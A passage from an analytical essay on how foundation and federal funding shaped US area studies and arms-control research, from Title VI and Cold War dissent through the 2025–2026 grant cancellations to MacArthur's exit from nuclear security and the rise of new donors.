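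Even at those centres, scholars could serve the government without obeying it. Many of the Russian Institute's students took government jobs, but a colleague of Mosely's remembered its teachers as rather aloof. In the oral history that PONARS Eurasia (2018) drew on, she recalled that Mosely once declined President Johnson's invitation to a meeting because he had a seminar to teach. The refugee interviews also produced findings that a psychological warfare office might not have wanted. Alex Inkeles and Raymond Bauer reported in *The Soviet Citizen* (1959) that even people who had fled the Soviet Union approved of its free medical care and state-owned heavy industry.

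### The National Defense Education Act

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans concluded that their schools and universities had fallen behind. Congress responded the next year with the National Defense Education Act. Most of it concerned science, student loans and schools, but Title VI offered money for university centres that taught foreign languages and the regions where people spoke them. Title VI has since become part of the Higher Education Act.

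The government would fund teaching in a language only if the country needed people who spoke it and such teaching was not readily available. Universities had to find at least half of a centre's costs themselves. Students could get fellowships if they planned to teach or enter public service. Until 1962, anyone who received money under the act had to sign a statement that they did not believe in overthrowing the government. This tested students' opinions directly, but it concerned only their general loyalty and gave officials no say over what a historian of Vietnam might publish.

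Unlike USAID's population programmes, Title VI did not commit its recipients to one remedy for one problem. It also did not replace the foundations immediately. Ford continued to make large grants for several years, hoping that Washington would take over more of the cost under the International Education Act of 1966. Congress passed the act but never funded it. Ford reduced its support anyway, whereas the founders of the agricultural centres had found other donors before they stepped back. By about 1970 the boom was over.

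### Dissent over Vietnam and the Middle East

George Kahin directed Cornell University's Southeast Asia Program, which was started with Rockefeller money in 1950. It was one of the few centres that could train the Vietnam experts the government lacked. In May 1965 Kahin was the main speaker against the Vietnam War at a national debate in Washington, and two years later he and the political scientist John Lewis published a critical history of American involvement in Vietnam.

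Younger scholars went further and criticised their own profession. In 1968 a group of graduate students and junior teachers formed the Committee of Concerned Asian Scholars. In a founding statement they objected to the war and to "the complicity or silence of our profession" about it. Their journal, the *Bulletin of Concerned Asian Scholars*, examined who had paid for modern China studies and what the donors had wanted in return. Some of the field's most senior figures, including the Harvard historian John Fairbank, had taught their critics. Cumings's 1997 article on the Cold War origins of area studies appeared in the same journal, so the harshest history of the field comes largely from people trained in it.

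In 1971 another group of activists and scholars founded the Middle East Research and Information Project (MERIP) to provide the American left with reporting on the region, including on oil companies, the Palestinians and American arms sales. MERIP was funded mainly by subscriptions and gifts and operated outside the universities, although academics wrote many of its articles. The mainstream Middle East Studies Association had existed only since 1966. An earlier association had disappeared, apparently because of its Zionist connections, and Lockman found that members of the new one were soon arguing about politics, diversity and internal democracy.

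The best-known attack came from Edward Said, a Palestinian American professor of literature at Columbia. In *Orientalism* (1978), he argued that European writers and scholars had invented an "Orient" that was timeless, irrational and unable to speak for itself. He argued that this picture made it easier for Britain and France to rule the region, and that their rule gave their scholars access and authority. He thought American area studies had inherited both the picture and the relationship with power, but used social-science vocabulary in place of the older scholarship on texts.

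Bernard Lewis, a historian of Islam at Princeton, replied in 1982 that Said had left out the scholars who fitted his theory worst. German universities had led much of the research on Islam, though Germany had no Middle Eastern empire, and European scholars had begun to study Arabic long before European states were strong enough to conquer Arab countries. This is a good objection to the claim that empire produced the scholarship, but it has little bearing on American area studies after 1945, where the strategic interest is well documented. Said's book still changed what many younger scholars worked on. Lockman thinks the intellectual changes of the 1980s ended the long search for a single theory of Middle East studies, because people stopped believing that the field needed one.

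Scholars also disputed the government's factual claims. In 1984 the Latin American Studies Association sent a delegation to observe Nicaragua's election, which the Reagan administration had dismissed as a sham. The delegation reported that the voting and the count were fair, and blamed the American government for encouraging some opposition leaders to stay out. Its members might have been too sympathetic to the Nicaraguan government, but their own government certainly hadn't wanted that finding.

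### Why the scholars could dissent

Tenure only partly explains this dissent. A university could not easily dismiss Kahin or Said for his views, and Said, whose post was in English and comparative literature, did not need area-studies grants. But most founders of the Committee of Concerned Asian Scholars did not have tenure. Tenure had also not been enough protection in the early 1950s. Owen Lattimore, an expert on Mongolia and China at Johns Hopkins University, kept his job when Senator Joseph McCarthy accused him of being a Soviet spy, but he spent five years defending himself, and the university closed the school he directed.

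The source of people's salaries probably mattered as much. In the 1960s universities were hiring quickly and needed teachers of Chinese history or Arabic, whatever their views on the war. Universities paid these salaries from their own budgets, partly because the government would not cover more than half of a centre's costs. A historian could therefore offend the State Department and still have a teaching job, while a population expert who offended USAID could lose the contract that paid for his research.

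Title VI also let each university centre select its own fellows, although government officials chose which centres and languages to support. *Title VI Today and the Future(s) of SEEES* (Magdó 2026) describes the present version, in which centres run the competitions and judge applicants on merit, with some preference for financial need. An official who wanted to keep critics of the war out of Asian studies would have had to work through dozens of university committees.

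Ford and the government also had difficulty selecting for opinion, because they were choosing students in their early twenties who did not yet know much about the countries they would study. The Rockefeller Foundation, by contrast, had known Notestein's work for years before it funded him. Training then sent many of the students abroad, where some came to like people whom their government was bombing or whose rulers it was arming. A funder that pays for language training and fieldwork gives students a source of information other than the funder. Other students came back with their opinions unchanged, or went to work for the CIA.

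Dissent was still risky. When hiring slowed in the 1970s, young scholars with a political reputation had more to fear from cautious departments. Foreign governments could also punish dissenters. In 1966 Benedict Anderson, one of Kahin's students, helped write a paper disputing the Indonesian army's account of the previous year's attempted coup, and Indonesia later banned him from the country for more than two decades. Self-censorship is harder to detect, but a student who hoped for an Indonesian research visa would have known about Anderson and might have picked a less controversial subject.

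### The quarrel with the social sciences

The end of the Cold War weakened the strategic case for the field. Meanwhile, many political scientists and economists had come to prefer general theories that they could test in any country, often using statistics or models of people pursuing their own interests. Robert Bates, a Harvard political scientist who had done fieldwork in Africa, wrote in 1996 that a consensus had formed in universities that area studies "has failed to generate scientific knowledge". He thought general theory could turn area specialists' extensive knowledge of particular places into explanations that applied elsewhere.

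Chalmers Johnson, who had spent his career studying Japan, thought this was backwards. In 1994, he and E. B. Keehn complained that theorists were explaining Japanese politics with assumptions taken from American politics, and that some could not read the evidence that would have corrected them. Lockman makes the related point that research on other regions had also influenced the disciplines, by forcing social scientists to ask whether their supposedly universal claims were true outside the West.

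The disciplines had more power than area studies because they controlled most of the jobs. An area-studies centre could organise seminars and share out fellowships, but departments of history or political science usually hired and promoted the professors. A young political scientist who spent three years learning Thai would have published less than her peers when she applied for a job, and the people judging her might not think her Thai made up for it. Area scholars had gained independence from their donors partly by joining ordinary departments, but their careers then depended on what those departments considered good research.

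In 1996 the SSRC dissolved its regional committees, including the one for the Middle East, and reorganised its international work around global themes. Cumings attacked the decision, although he had a low opinion of the committees' origins. The following year Ford announced a $25 million initiative to revive area studies by connecting regions that scholars usually treated separately. The foundations that had built the field had not entirely withdrawn, but it now had other sources of money, and they were encouraging it to rethink the regional divisions they had helped create.

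Federal interest in area studies revived after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when intelligence agencies could not find enough people who spoke Arabic, Farsi or Urdu, but the extra money brought scrutiny. Martin Kramer, an American-Israeli historian, had just published a book accusing Middle East scholars of following Said and misjudging political Islam. Partly in response to such complaints, the House of Representatives passed a bill in 2003 to create an advisory board for Title VI, but the Senate did not take it up. A 2008 law instead required applicants to explain how they would include a wide range of views. In 2019 the Education Department threatened to withhold a grant from a Middle East programme run by Duke University and the University of North Carolina because it thought the programme paid too much attention to the positive side of Islam, but the programme kept the grant.

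Funding was also becoming less certain. Congress cut the Education Department's budget for international education by about 40 percent in 2011, from roughly $126 million to $76 million. By 2025 it had recovered to only $85.7 million, of which $75.4 million was for Title VI, according to the *Fiscal Year 2026 International Education Appropriations Request* from NAFSA, an association of international educators.

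### The cancelled grants of 2025

In the spring of 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the office that ran Title VI and gave its work to four people with other duties. On 10 September it ended the grants. In its *Notice of Non-Continuation of Grant Award* (2025), the Education Department told grantees that language and area programmes were not a priority of the administration and did not "advance American interests or values". Congress had set a total budget for higher education programmes that year without dividing it among them, so the department was able to move the money elsewhere. All 228 grantees received the same notice, which identified no faults in their individual work.

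Grantees had seven days to ask the department to reconsider, although it had already told them that no money was left. The Council of National Resource Centers, which represents many of the centres, surveyed the 124 grantees in the two largest programmes, one for centres and one for fellowships. The two programmes together were worth about $60 million a year. About 90 percent of the grantees answered, and 80 of those, roughly seven in ten, had filed requests. The department rejected the requests by the end of the month with another identical letter. Magdó, who sits on the council's board and helps to run a centre at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks the requests were still worth filing because they left a record of what the programmes had achieved.

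The department cancelled more than $30 million in fellowships for around 1,900 students, about $16,000 each. Centres had already chosen the students but could send only tentative offers. Many centres used leftover grants and university money to support those who had planned to study through the academic year, but they could not cover everyone.

Thirteen centres for Russian and East European studies also lost a total of $3.3 million, about $250,000 each. Most of their professors stayed because universities paid their salaries. The people at risk were fellowship coordinators, staff who worked with schools and the public, and lecturers in less common languages. Some received layoff notices. Some universities froze hiring or ended language posts, and the University of Texas at Austin merged several language departments.

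The University of North Carolina planned to close all six of its area studies centres, but dropped the plan after receiving more than 400 pages of letters from students, schools, prison directors and foreign partners. A centre seems safer if people outside the university would miss it. But the employees whose job was to build outside connections were among those most dependent on federal money.

### Congress restores the money and the White House cancels it

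President Trump asked Congress to give Title VI no money in 2026, but members of both parties supported the funding. The budget he signed on 3 February included $70.4 million for it, $5 million less than the year before. Congress also told the Education Department to keep enough staff to run the programmes, and asked for a report every two weeks.

In June, the Education Department and the State Department offered $70 million through a new programme, Centers Aligned with Areas for National Need, instead of the Education Department's usual competition. Blake (2026), in *How Trump’s Pocket Rescissions Could Affect Higher Ed*, reported that universities had 25 days to apply. The Education Department expected to make about 50 awards, which NAICU's *ED and State Departments to Award $80 Million in International Education Grants* listed as $1.2 million to $1.4 million for four years. If that is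 the total for each centre, each would receive $300,000 to $350,000 a year, and one year's budget would have paid for all four years.

In its notice of the competition, the department asked for languages of "strategic importance" to American security and prosperity. Its examples included Hausa, Urdu and Mandarin, but also Spanish and Italian, which American universities already teach widely. The 1958 act had reserved support for languages that were hard to study. The new list was so broad that it gave applicants little idea of what officials wanted, and so more reason to guess.

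The White House budget office has to release funds before a department can spend them. By 1 September it had released only $618,000 of an expected $122 million for international education and two vocational programmes combined, according to Education Week (2026).

On 25 September, five days before the money expired, the White House announced it was cancelling $70 million for what it called "woke international education". The sum was almost exactly Title VI's budget for the year. The cancellation was part of an $810 million package covering several agencies. *White House Tries to Cancel Millions for International Ed Programs* (Knott, 2026) reported that officials complained of "wasteful and divisive projects", and gave dissertations on queer and trans communities abroad as an example.

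This manoeuvre is called a *pocket rescission*. A 1974 law lets the president ask Congress to cancel money it has approved, and hold the money back for 45 days while Congress considers the request. If Congress does nothing, he must release it. But money held back on 25 September expires on 30 September, so he gets the cancellation without a vote. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, considers this illegal because it lets the president make a decision that belongs to Congress. Spitalniak (2026) reports in *Trump targets $70M for international scholars in $810M funding clawback* that the GAO repeated this view four days after the announcement. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate's appropriations committee, also called the cancellation a clear violation of the law.

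The White House bases its argument on the text of the 1974 law, which stops a president from delaying spending beyond the end of a fiscal year but includes no such limit for money he has asked Congress to cancel. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* explains that the budget office infers Congress left the limit out on purpose. GAO replies that the law requires the government to release money in time for agencies to spend it sensibly. The White House's reading would also make the 45-day limit useless at the end of every year, which Congress is unlikely to have intended.

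The courts had not settled the matter by early October 2026. In 2025 a federal judge ruled against a similar cancellation of $4.9 billion in foreign aid, but the Supreme Court paused that ruling and the administration kept the money. The Supreme Court's order was provisional and did not decide whether pocket rescissions are legal. A group of states sued over the new package on 30 September 2026. Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026) lists seven, including California and Michigan, while States United's *Sharing the Facts About Last-Minute Funding Cuts* counts eight. By 2 October a judge in a separate case had paused the cancellation of some housing grants, but Roll Call reported no ruling on the international education money. The old grantees' permission to spend leftover funds also expired no later than 30 September, so the centres lost both sources of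 money on about the same day.

The White House objected to the content of the research, but the same administration also cut off the population surveys and the wheat breeders, who had given it much less cause for complaint. This makes it less likely that the area studies cuts were delayed punishment for fifty years of dissent. The defenders of Title VI have mostly returned to the reasons Congress had in 1958. Fanta Aw, who runs NAFSA, told Blake that the programmes had supplied speakers of critical languages after the 2001 attacks and during Russia's war in Ukraine. Scholars who want area studies kept separate from national security now depend on colleagues who defend the field on those grounds.

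### How independent area studies became

Area studies no longer depends on money from the foundations that built it. Carnegie, Rockefeller and Ford have long been minor sources of funding, and universities pay the professors. Title VI only ever covered part of the budget, but it paid for much of what universities would not fund themselves, such as fellowships and teaching in languages that attract very few students.

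Scholars have largely chosen their own research questions since the 1960s, and the SSRC's committees never managed to set them. Funders have had more influence over which regions and languages scholars could afford to study. *The Decline and Fall of Area Studies*, published in Foreign Exchanges, notes that many of the best-paid opportunities for language training and fieldwork came through government awards. These include the Boren fellowships, which Congress created in 1991 and the Defense Department funds. Several area-studies associations objected to the programme's links with intelligence agencies, but students still applied.

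Of the fields covered so far, area studies has the strongest record of findings that went against its funders. Demographers took 28 years to reject much of Coale and Hoover's argument in an official report, while prominent Asia scholars were opposing the Vietnam War within seven years of the 1958 act. But the two cases are not quite equivalent. The population donors had made a claim about births and income, which research could show to be wrong, whereas the founders of area studies had mainly claimed that America needed experts. Scholars who used their expertise to argue against the war rejected the idea that experts should serve the government's purposes. That disagreement was as much about loyalty as about evidence, and it did not disprove the founders' claim.

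The centres survived Ford's funding cuts in the 1970s and the loss of the SSRC committees in 1996. In *The International Infrastructure of Area Studies Centers*, Friedman and Miller-Idriss describe them as structures that universities have kept from an earlier period of international expansion. It is not yet clear whether they can also survive the loss of Title VI funding, and some parts of a centre will probably cope better than others. A tenured historian of Central Asia can keep working without a grant, but the lecturer who teaches her graduate students Kazakh often cannot. Without that language teaching, the historian may have no trained successor.

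## Arms control: a field its funders left

Arms control means limiting weapons by agreement, such as by capping each side's missiles. From 1973 the Ford Foundation paid for several university centres where people could study arms control full-time. Ford moved on to other subjects after the Cold War, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had been spending far more than Ford, left the field after 2023. Governments had taken over the funding of demography and the agricultural centres from the foundations, and area studies had US federal funding under Title VI. No government did the same for arms control, perhaps because its researchers so often questioned what governments were spending on weapons.

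The American government had paid for some of the earliest work. The RAND Corporation began in 1946 as a project of the US Army Air Forces, and attracted university researchers such as the economist Thomas Schelling. From 1960, a group of physicists known as Jason spent their summers advising the government. Ford's first contribution, in the early 1960s, was a grant for a study group of professors from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

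### McGeorge Bundy's centres

McGeorge Bundy became president of the Ford Foundation in 1966. He had been a dean at Harvard and President Kennedy's national security adviser, and had played a large part in expanding the American war in Vietnam. He and Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had advised President Eisenhower on disarmament, worried that the existing arms control experts belonged to the Second World War generation and that nobody was training their successors. According to a story still told at Harvard, the two men planned the university centres over a pitcher of martinis in Aspen, Colorado, and sketched the idea on a napkin.

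In March 1973 Ford's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control and international security, after a report from consultants Bundy had brought together. Harvard received $3 million of this, and Cornell received $400,000 over five years. MIT and a graduate institute in Geneva were also among the first recipients, and Stanford received a grant at about the same time. Ford wrote in its annual report that the money was for training scholars who could give expert guidance and for "replenishment of the intellectual capital" of the field.

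Bundy treated the grants as a personal priority and avoided the foundation's normal procedures. Ford approached the universities itself, so Harvard did not have to write a long proposal or compete with anyone. This was quick and let Ford commit money for years at a time. It also meant that most of the money went to Harvard, where Bundy had been dean, for a plan he had worked out with a friend there. Outsiders had no chance to suggest a better use for it.

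Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs supported 11 fellows in its first year and 21 in its second. More than 400 passed through it over the next 25 years. Ashton Carter, one of Harvard's arms-control scholars, and William Perry of Stanford both became secretary of defense. Ford had wanted experts whom governments would listen to, and in that sense its plan worked very well.

Cornell's programme was less close to power. The chemist Franklin Long founded it in 1970 as the Peace Studies Program. President Nixon had earlier refused to let Long run the National Science Foundation because Long opposed missile defences. The programme's first project was a study of the American air war in Indochina and its civilian casualties, by physicists and political scientists who opposed the war. The study came out in 1972, and military academies were still assigning it decades later. Ford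 gave the programme $400,000 in 1973.

Bundy was therefore willing to fund people who had documented the harm done by a war he had helped to expand. But the subject he chose, arms control, was a moderate cause that left out more radical views. The agreements of the 1970s let the United States and the Soviet Union keep building weapons until each had tens of thousands. Someone who thought the treaties merely made the arms race orderly could get a fellowship at one of the new centres, but most of the work there was about improving the treaties.

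### Cornell's endowment

In 1978, as the first grant was running out, Ford offered Cornell a second one, meant to keep the programme going permanently. It came with several conditions. The purposes in the table are inferred from the agreement's wording.

| Term | What it was probably meant to prevent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The money supports the programme until 1988, and is a permanent endowment after that | The programme closing when Ford's grants end | The programme survived |
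| Cornell adds $250,000 to Ford's $500,000 | The university treating the programme as Ford's responsibility | The fund started with $750,000 |
| Cornell also pays $30,000 a year, on top of the fund's income | The university cutting its own support once the fund produces an income | Cornell never paid it |
| The $30,000 rises in response to inflation, in line with the university's budget | Rising prices making the payment worthless | There was no payment to increase |

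Cornell's first grant from Ford had been worth $80,000 a year. At a spending rate of 5 percent, a fund of $750,000 provides $37,500 a year, and the university's annual payment of $30,000 would have brought the total to $67,500. Without that payment, the programme had less than half of what Ford had been giving.

The last clause is ambiguous because it mentions both inflation and the university's budget. Inflation was high in 1978, and Ford probably did not want to make Cornell raise the payment as fast as prices if Cornell's budget could not keep up. University budgets have since grown much faster than prices. Even if the payment had only kept pace with inflation, it would have been nearly $150,000 a year by 2025.

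In his acceptance letter to Bundy, Cornell's president, Frank Rhodes, went further than Ford had asked and said the university would look for more endowment so that the income would hold its value. Five years later Judith Reppy, a member of the programme, discovered this commitment. One of Cornell's vice presidents wrote to a colleague that the university might be "delinquent" on it and that "we have not done this". Members of the programme were still raising the matter in 2016, without success. Cornell has provided some office space and administrative help, but less of both over time.

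Nobody enforced the agreement, although the university knew about it. Only Ford had real leverage, since it could have threatened to ask for its money back. The agreement was meant for a time when Ford had stopped paying attention, but its conditions needed somebody at Ford to keep checking them. Bundy left the foundation in 1979, the year after the agreement, and his successors became more interested in social justice and education. New staff had little reason to read an old letter about a programme Ford no longer funded. The programme's members had a reason to enforce the agreement, but they depended on the university's administrators for their offices and were badly placed to fight them.

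Ford later endowed Harvard's centre too. In 1997 the Belfer family endowed it again, and it is now the Belfer Center. Harvard's advantage was that it could find a second rich donor in return for naming a famous centre after the family, so it did not have to rely on a promise its own administrators had made twenty years earlier.

MacArthur tried a similar bargain in 2002. It offered to pay for new university posts for scientists who would work on security policy, if the universities agreed to keep the posts afterwards. Many recipients used the money for posts they already had. Cornell, which had earlier ignored another donor's conditions, created a new post as MacArthur intended, with its provost's support. Whether a university honours such conditions therefore seems to depend a good deal on who is in charge when it has to start paying.

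### MacArthur under Ruth Adams

MacArthur began its programme on peace and international cooperation in 1984. Ruth Adams, its first director, had edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear danger, for many years. In seven years she helped distribute $133 million to 655 recipients, or about $19 million a year. Ford's $4.5 million in 1973 was small by comparison, even allowing for inflation.

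Adams also funded a wider range of people than Bundy, who had mostly chosen centres led by scientists and foreign-policy specialists. She encouraged anthropologists, sociologists and literary scholars to study security too. Her grants went to Harvard and Cornell, but also to individuals such as Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. Her 655 recipients received about $200,000 each on average, whereas Ford had given Harvard $3 million at once. Having so many recipients made the field harder for anyone to steer, including its funder.

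Some of the physicists MacArthur supported campaigned against nuclear weapons as well as studying them. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to build a missile defence system, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars. Experts at Cornell argued that it would not work and would make nuclear war more likely, and they organised a boycott with colleagues in Illinois. By 1987 more than half of the physicists in the top 20 American departments had pledged not to work on it. They risked losing government contracts but not MacArthur's goodwill, because the foundation also wanted fewer nuclear weapons.

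Michael Krepon, a veteran arms-control analyst, gives the foundations much of the credit for what came next. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, he argues that a treaty ending nuclear tests was inconceivable without the arms-control community. He adds that there was no plan for securing Soviet nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union fell apart until researchers at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution devised one. The second example is stronger, because it credits specific researchers with a plan the government lacked. But Krepon was appealing to donors, and the end of the Cold War had many other causes.

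### The funders lose interest

The Ford and W. Alton Jones foundations began to withdraw in the 1990s because they saw few chances for grants to change policy, according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. The danger seemed smaller. *Foundations In Security*, Pasic's survey for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, found that some foundations were also broadening their idea of security to include the environment, migration and development. MacArthur reorganised its grants into two programmes, one called Global Security and Sustainability.

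Pasic reports that grants for peace, security and international affairs fell while total foundation giving rose. The decline is hard to measure, though, because one foundation might count a grant for research on water shortages as security while another counts it as environmental work. Either way, that money was not available to an expert on missile treaties.

The Hewlett Foundation started a nuclear programme in 2008 and made its last grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). Hewlett had always meant the programme to be temporary, although it set no end date at the start.

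The federal government did not help much either. Congress founded the United States Institute of Peace in 1984, but its support for university researchers was mostly fellowships for doctoral students. From 2008 the Defense Department funded social science through its Minerva programme, usually spending $15 million to $20 million a year. Critics expected this money to make researchers less critical of the government, but it did not stop Jason Lyall, a political scientist, from finding that American airstrikes in Afghanistan and Iraq were associated with more frequent and deadlier insurgent attacks afterwards. Some officials who heard him were delighted, because they thought they could use such predictable attacks to choose targets. They offered him newer data in return for his help, and he declined. In 2025 the Trump administration ended Minerva and fired most of the staff of the Institute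 of Peace. Peace research institutes in European cities such as Oslo, Stockholm and Frankfurt have operated since the 1960s with steadier funding.

The new private money of this period had a different purpose. Foundations set up by the industrialists Charles and David Koch, who disliked American military interventions, spent about $25 million on university centres for international security between 2015 and 2019. Harvard and MIT accepted a joint grant of $3.7 million. Steven Miller, who directs a programme at the Belfer Center, defended Harvard's decision by arguing that the money would otherwise go to less competent or less scrupulous people. At Cornell, the peace programme's steering committee decided not to apply, partly because members had heard that the Charles Koch Foundation attached political conditions to its gifts. The programme could afford this decision partly because it had a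 small endowment.

### MacArthur's hundred-million-dollar bet

By 2015 the world had nearly 16,000 nuclear weapons, down from a peak of about 70,000, but governments had not disposed of highly enriched uranium and plutonium as quickly. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, enough remained for tens of thousands more weapons. MacArthur decided to concentrate its nuclear grants on ending production of these materials and eliminating the stockpiles. This was one of the foundation's "Big Bets", time-limited programmes with very ambitious goals.

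*Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation by the consulting firm ORS Impact, sets out how the grants were supposed to achieve this. Researchers would develop policies, arrange unofficial talks between rival countries and train more experts. By 2025 these efforts would help stabilise the *nuclear regime*, the treaties and habits that restrain governments. By 2030 governments would negotiate an agreement on the material. Between October 2014 and June 2020 MacArthur made 228 grants to 88 organisations, worth $100.8 million.

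The plan was more realistic in 2015 than it looks now. At a series of international summits during Barack Obama's presidency, many countries had agreed to reduce or give up their stocks. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, the United States withdrew over the next few years from the nuclear deal with Iran and from a treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles. In 2017 MacArthur's board moved more money into protecting the existing treaties, but the foundation kept its goals for 2025 and 2030.

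Gienapp and colleagues found that grantees had done much of what MacArthur paid them to do. Grantees produced credible proposals and kept unofficial talks going while official relations got worse. They also contributed to some government decisions, including the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina and the funding of research into running American submarines on uranium that is less useful for weapons. But the evaluators classed most of the work on treaties as "palliative", meaning it slowed a decline, and saw no "line of sight" from that work to a stable regime by 2025 or an agreement by 2030.

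The evaluators offered several possible reasons: the political environment was very difficult, their data might have missed some of the effects, and the plan had gaps. In particular, the plan did not explain how more expert advice would lead heads of government to want an agreement. Neither the number of nuclear weapons nor the number of countries with them had risen much, but the evaluators could not connect this to the grants. The MacArthur Foundation's summary warned that using the findings to judge the wider field would be "a misuse of this report".

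MacArthur reviewed the programme in late 2020, shortly before it published the evaluation, and decided to end its nuclear grants. Valerie Chang, who headed the nuclear team, gave the missing "line of sight" as the reason in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. This explains why MacArthur gave up on the goal, but not why it left the field. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* called it "puzzling" that the board had not instead chosen a goal its grantees could reach. The association, a small research and campaigning group in Washington, had an interest in the decision, since MacArthur provided $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget. But its objection is a good one, because from 2017 MacArthur had increasingly paid people to prevent things from getting worse, and it then judged the programme by whether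 the world was on course for a historic agreement.

Changes inside MacArthur probably mattered too. A new president had just arrived and was reviewing all of the foundation's programmes, and the officer in charge of nuclear grants had moved to another foundation. Few people remained who knew the subject well enough to argue for a different nuclear programme. Cornell had lost its protector at Ford in much the same way.

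There is also a case for MacArthur's decision. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports the foundation's defence that it could not support new causes without ending old ones. MacArthur had given $460 million to nuclear security over three decades before the Big Bet, and the treaties were weaker in 2020 than in 2015. A trustee could reasonably doubt that another $100 million would help, though the grantees could reply that matters might have been worse without their work.

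The foundation left gradually, spending another $30 million or so over three years on what it called "capstone" grants. The largest share, $12.8 million, went to ten established organisations as flexible support while they looked for other donors.

### How much of the field's money was MacArthur's?

Estimates of MacArthur's share of the field's philanthropy range from a third to more than half, though people who discuss its exit often say about 45 percent. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*, an announcement on an online forum, quotes two of these estimates. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) gives the figures for another. The amounts marked "about" in the table are calculated from the percentages.

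| Estimate | Field's philanthropy in a year | MacArthur's part | MacArthur's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace and Security Funding Index, 2018 | $51.9 million | about $28 million | 54% |
| ORS Impact | $81 million | about $36 million | 45% |
| Toma | $47 million | $15 million | about 32% |

Much of the disagreement seems to come from timing. The Big Bet's $100.8 million over nearly six years comes to about $18 million a year, close to Toma's average. MacArthur could have given $28 million or $36 million only in an unusually large year, perhaps one in which it recorded three-year grants in full when it awarded them.

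The totals for the field are also unreliable. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists figures from a database connected with the index. The database gives $83.7 million for 2018, far more than the $51.9 million above, and only $27.2 million for 2021. Funders may have reported some grants late, in which case the 2021 figure was probably also too low. MacArthur most likely supplied about a third of the money over several years and close to half in some of those years.

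Toma, who had worked for an association of peace and security funders, expected MacArthur's exit to leave a gap of only about $5 million a year. MacArthur had been giving $15 million a year, and a new funder, Longview Philanthropy, planned to give $10 million. She thought the figure was misleading because some organisations had hardly any large donor besides MacArthur, and Longview might not support them. She predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Her report urged more donors to join, and one of its sponsors was a fund that belongs to Founders Pledge, another new nuclear donor.

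The early evidence is less dramatic than her prediction, but not very encouraging. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) drew on interviews with 68 grantees, funders and experts. Nearly half of the ten established organisations had found some replacement money by the summer of 2024, but most of the ten doubted that they could carry on as before. A few grantees had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave. MacArthur had spent $5.5 million of its final grants on bringing in new people and organisations.

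### New donors with a different worry

Longview entered the field because MacArthur was leaving. It advises donors concerned about existential risks, which it takes to include nuclear war, whereas Bundy and Adams were thinking mainly of the Cold War. A donor who ranks dangers by whether they could end civilisation may want different research, for instance on how many people would starve after a war rather than on how many missiles a treaty should allow. Longview hired Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation for more than a decade, to lead its work in the field.

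In April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York formed a consortium with several of these donors. Its announcement, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025), lists Longview, Founders Pledge, the funder PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The consortium pledged up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reports that the money was to last two years, which comes to about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give.

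The consortium received nearly 500 applications for its first round and chose 12 projects in January 2026. They received $5.44 million in total, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the value of the promising proposals at more than $68 million. The field had plenty of ideas and people who wanted to work on them, though some applicants may have had other funding.

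Carnegie announced $8.2 million in nuclear grants of its own on the same day, including almost $3 million for eight of the consortium's projects. Counting that overlap once, the two announcements were worth about $10.7 million. This total excludes other donors to nuclear work, such as Ploughshares, which was still raising money in November 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) describes Carnegie as the largest private funder of nuclear security, with about $180 million in grants since 1983. MacArthur had given more than three times that amount before it left the field.

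Longview helped to pay for ten of the 12 projects, and Carnegie for eight. Several of the projects concern how a crisis between nuclear powers might escalate, and three concern weapons in space. None has disarmament in its title. One, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, will model the effects of a nuclear war, with money from Carnegie, Longview and PAX sapiens. A study like this could produce evidence that humanity would probably recover, which would be unwelcome to donors worried about existential risk.

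According to Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming Relevance*, each member of the consortium makes its own decisions and can offer to match what another gives. Longview may therefore still fund an applicant that Carnegie turns down. But the funders are few and read the same proposals, so researchers have good reason to write something that all of them will like. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish donor concerned with global catastrophes, has since joined the consortium. Its *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks* offered up to $1 million for a project in the second round, with decisions due in late autumn or winter 2026.

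### Think tanks and the nuclear industry

Many nuclear analysts work at think tanks, which can also take grants from defence companies and governments. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas of Sciences Po, a university in Paris, asked whether this money limits what analysts say. They looked up the funders of 45 of the world's top-ranked think tanks on foreign affairs and national security, and interviewed analysts and grant managers. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) dates the study to late December 2022.

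All 45 acknowledged receiving money from companies that make nuclear weapons, governments that rely on nuclear deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate), or both. Donors who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons gave tiny amounts by comparison.

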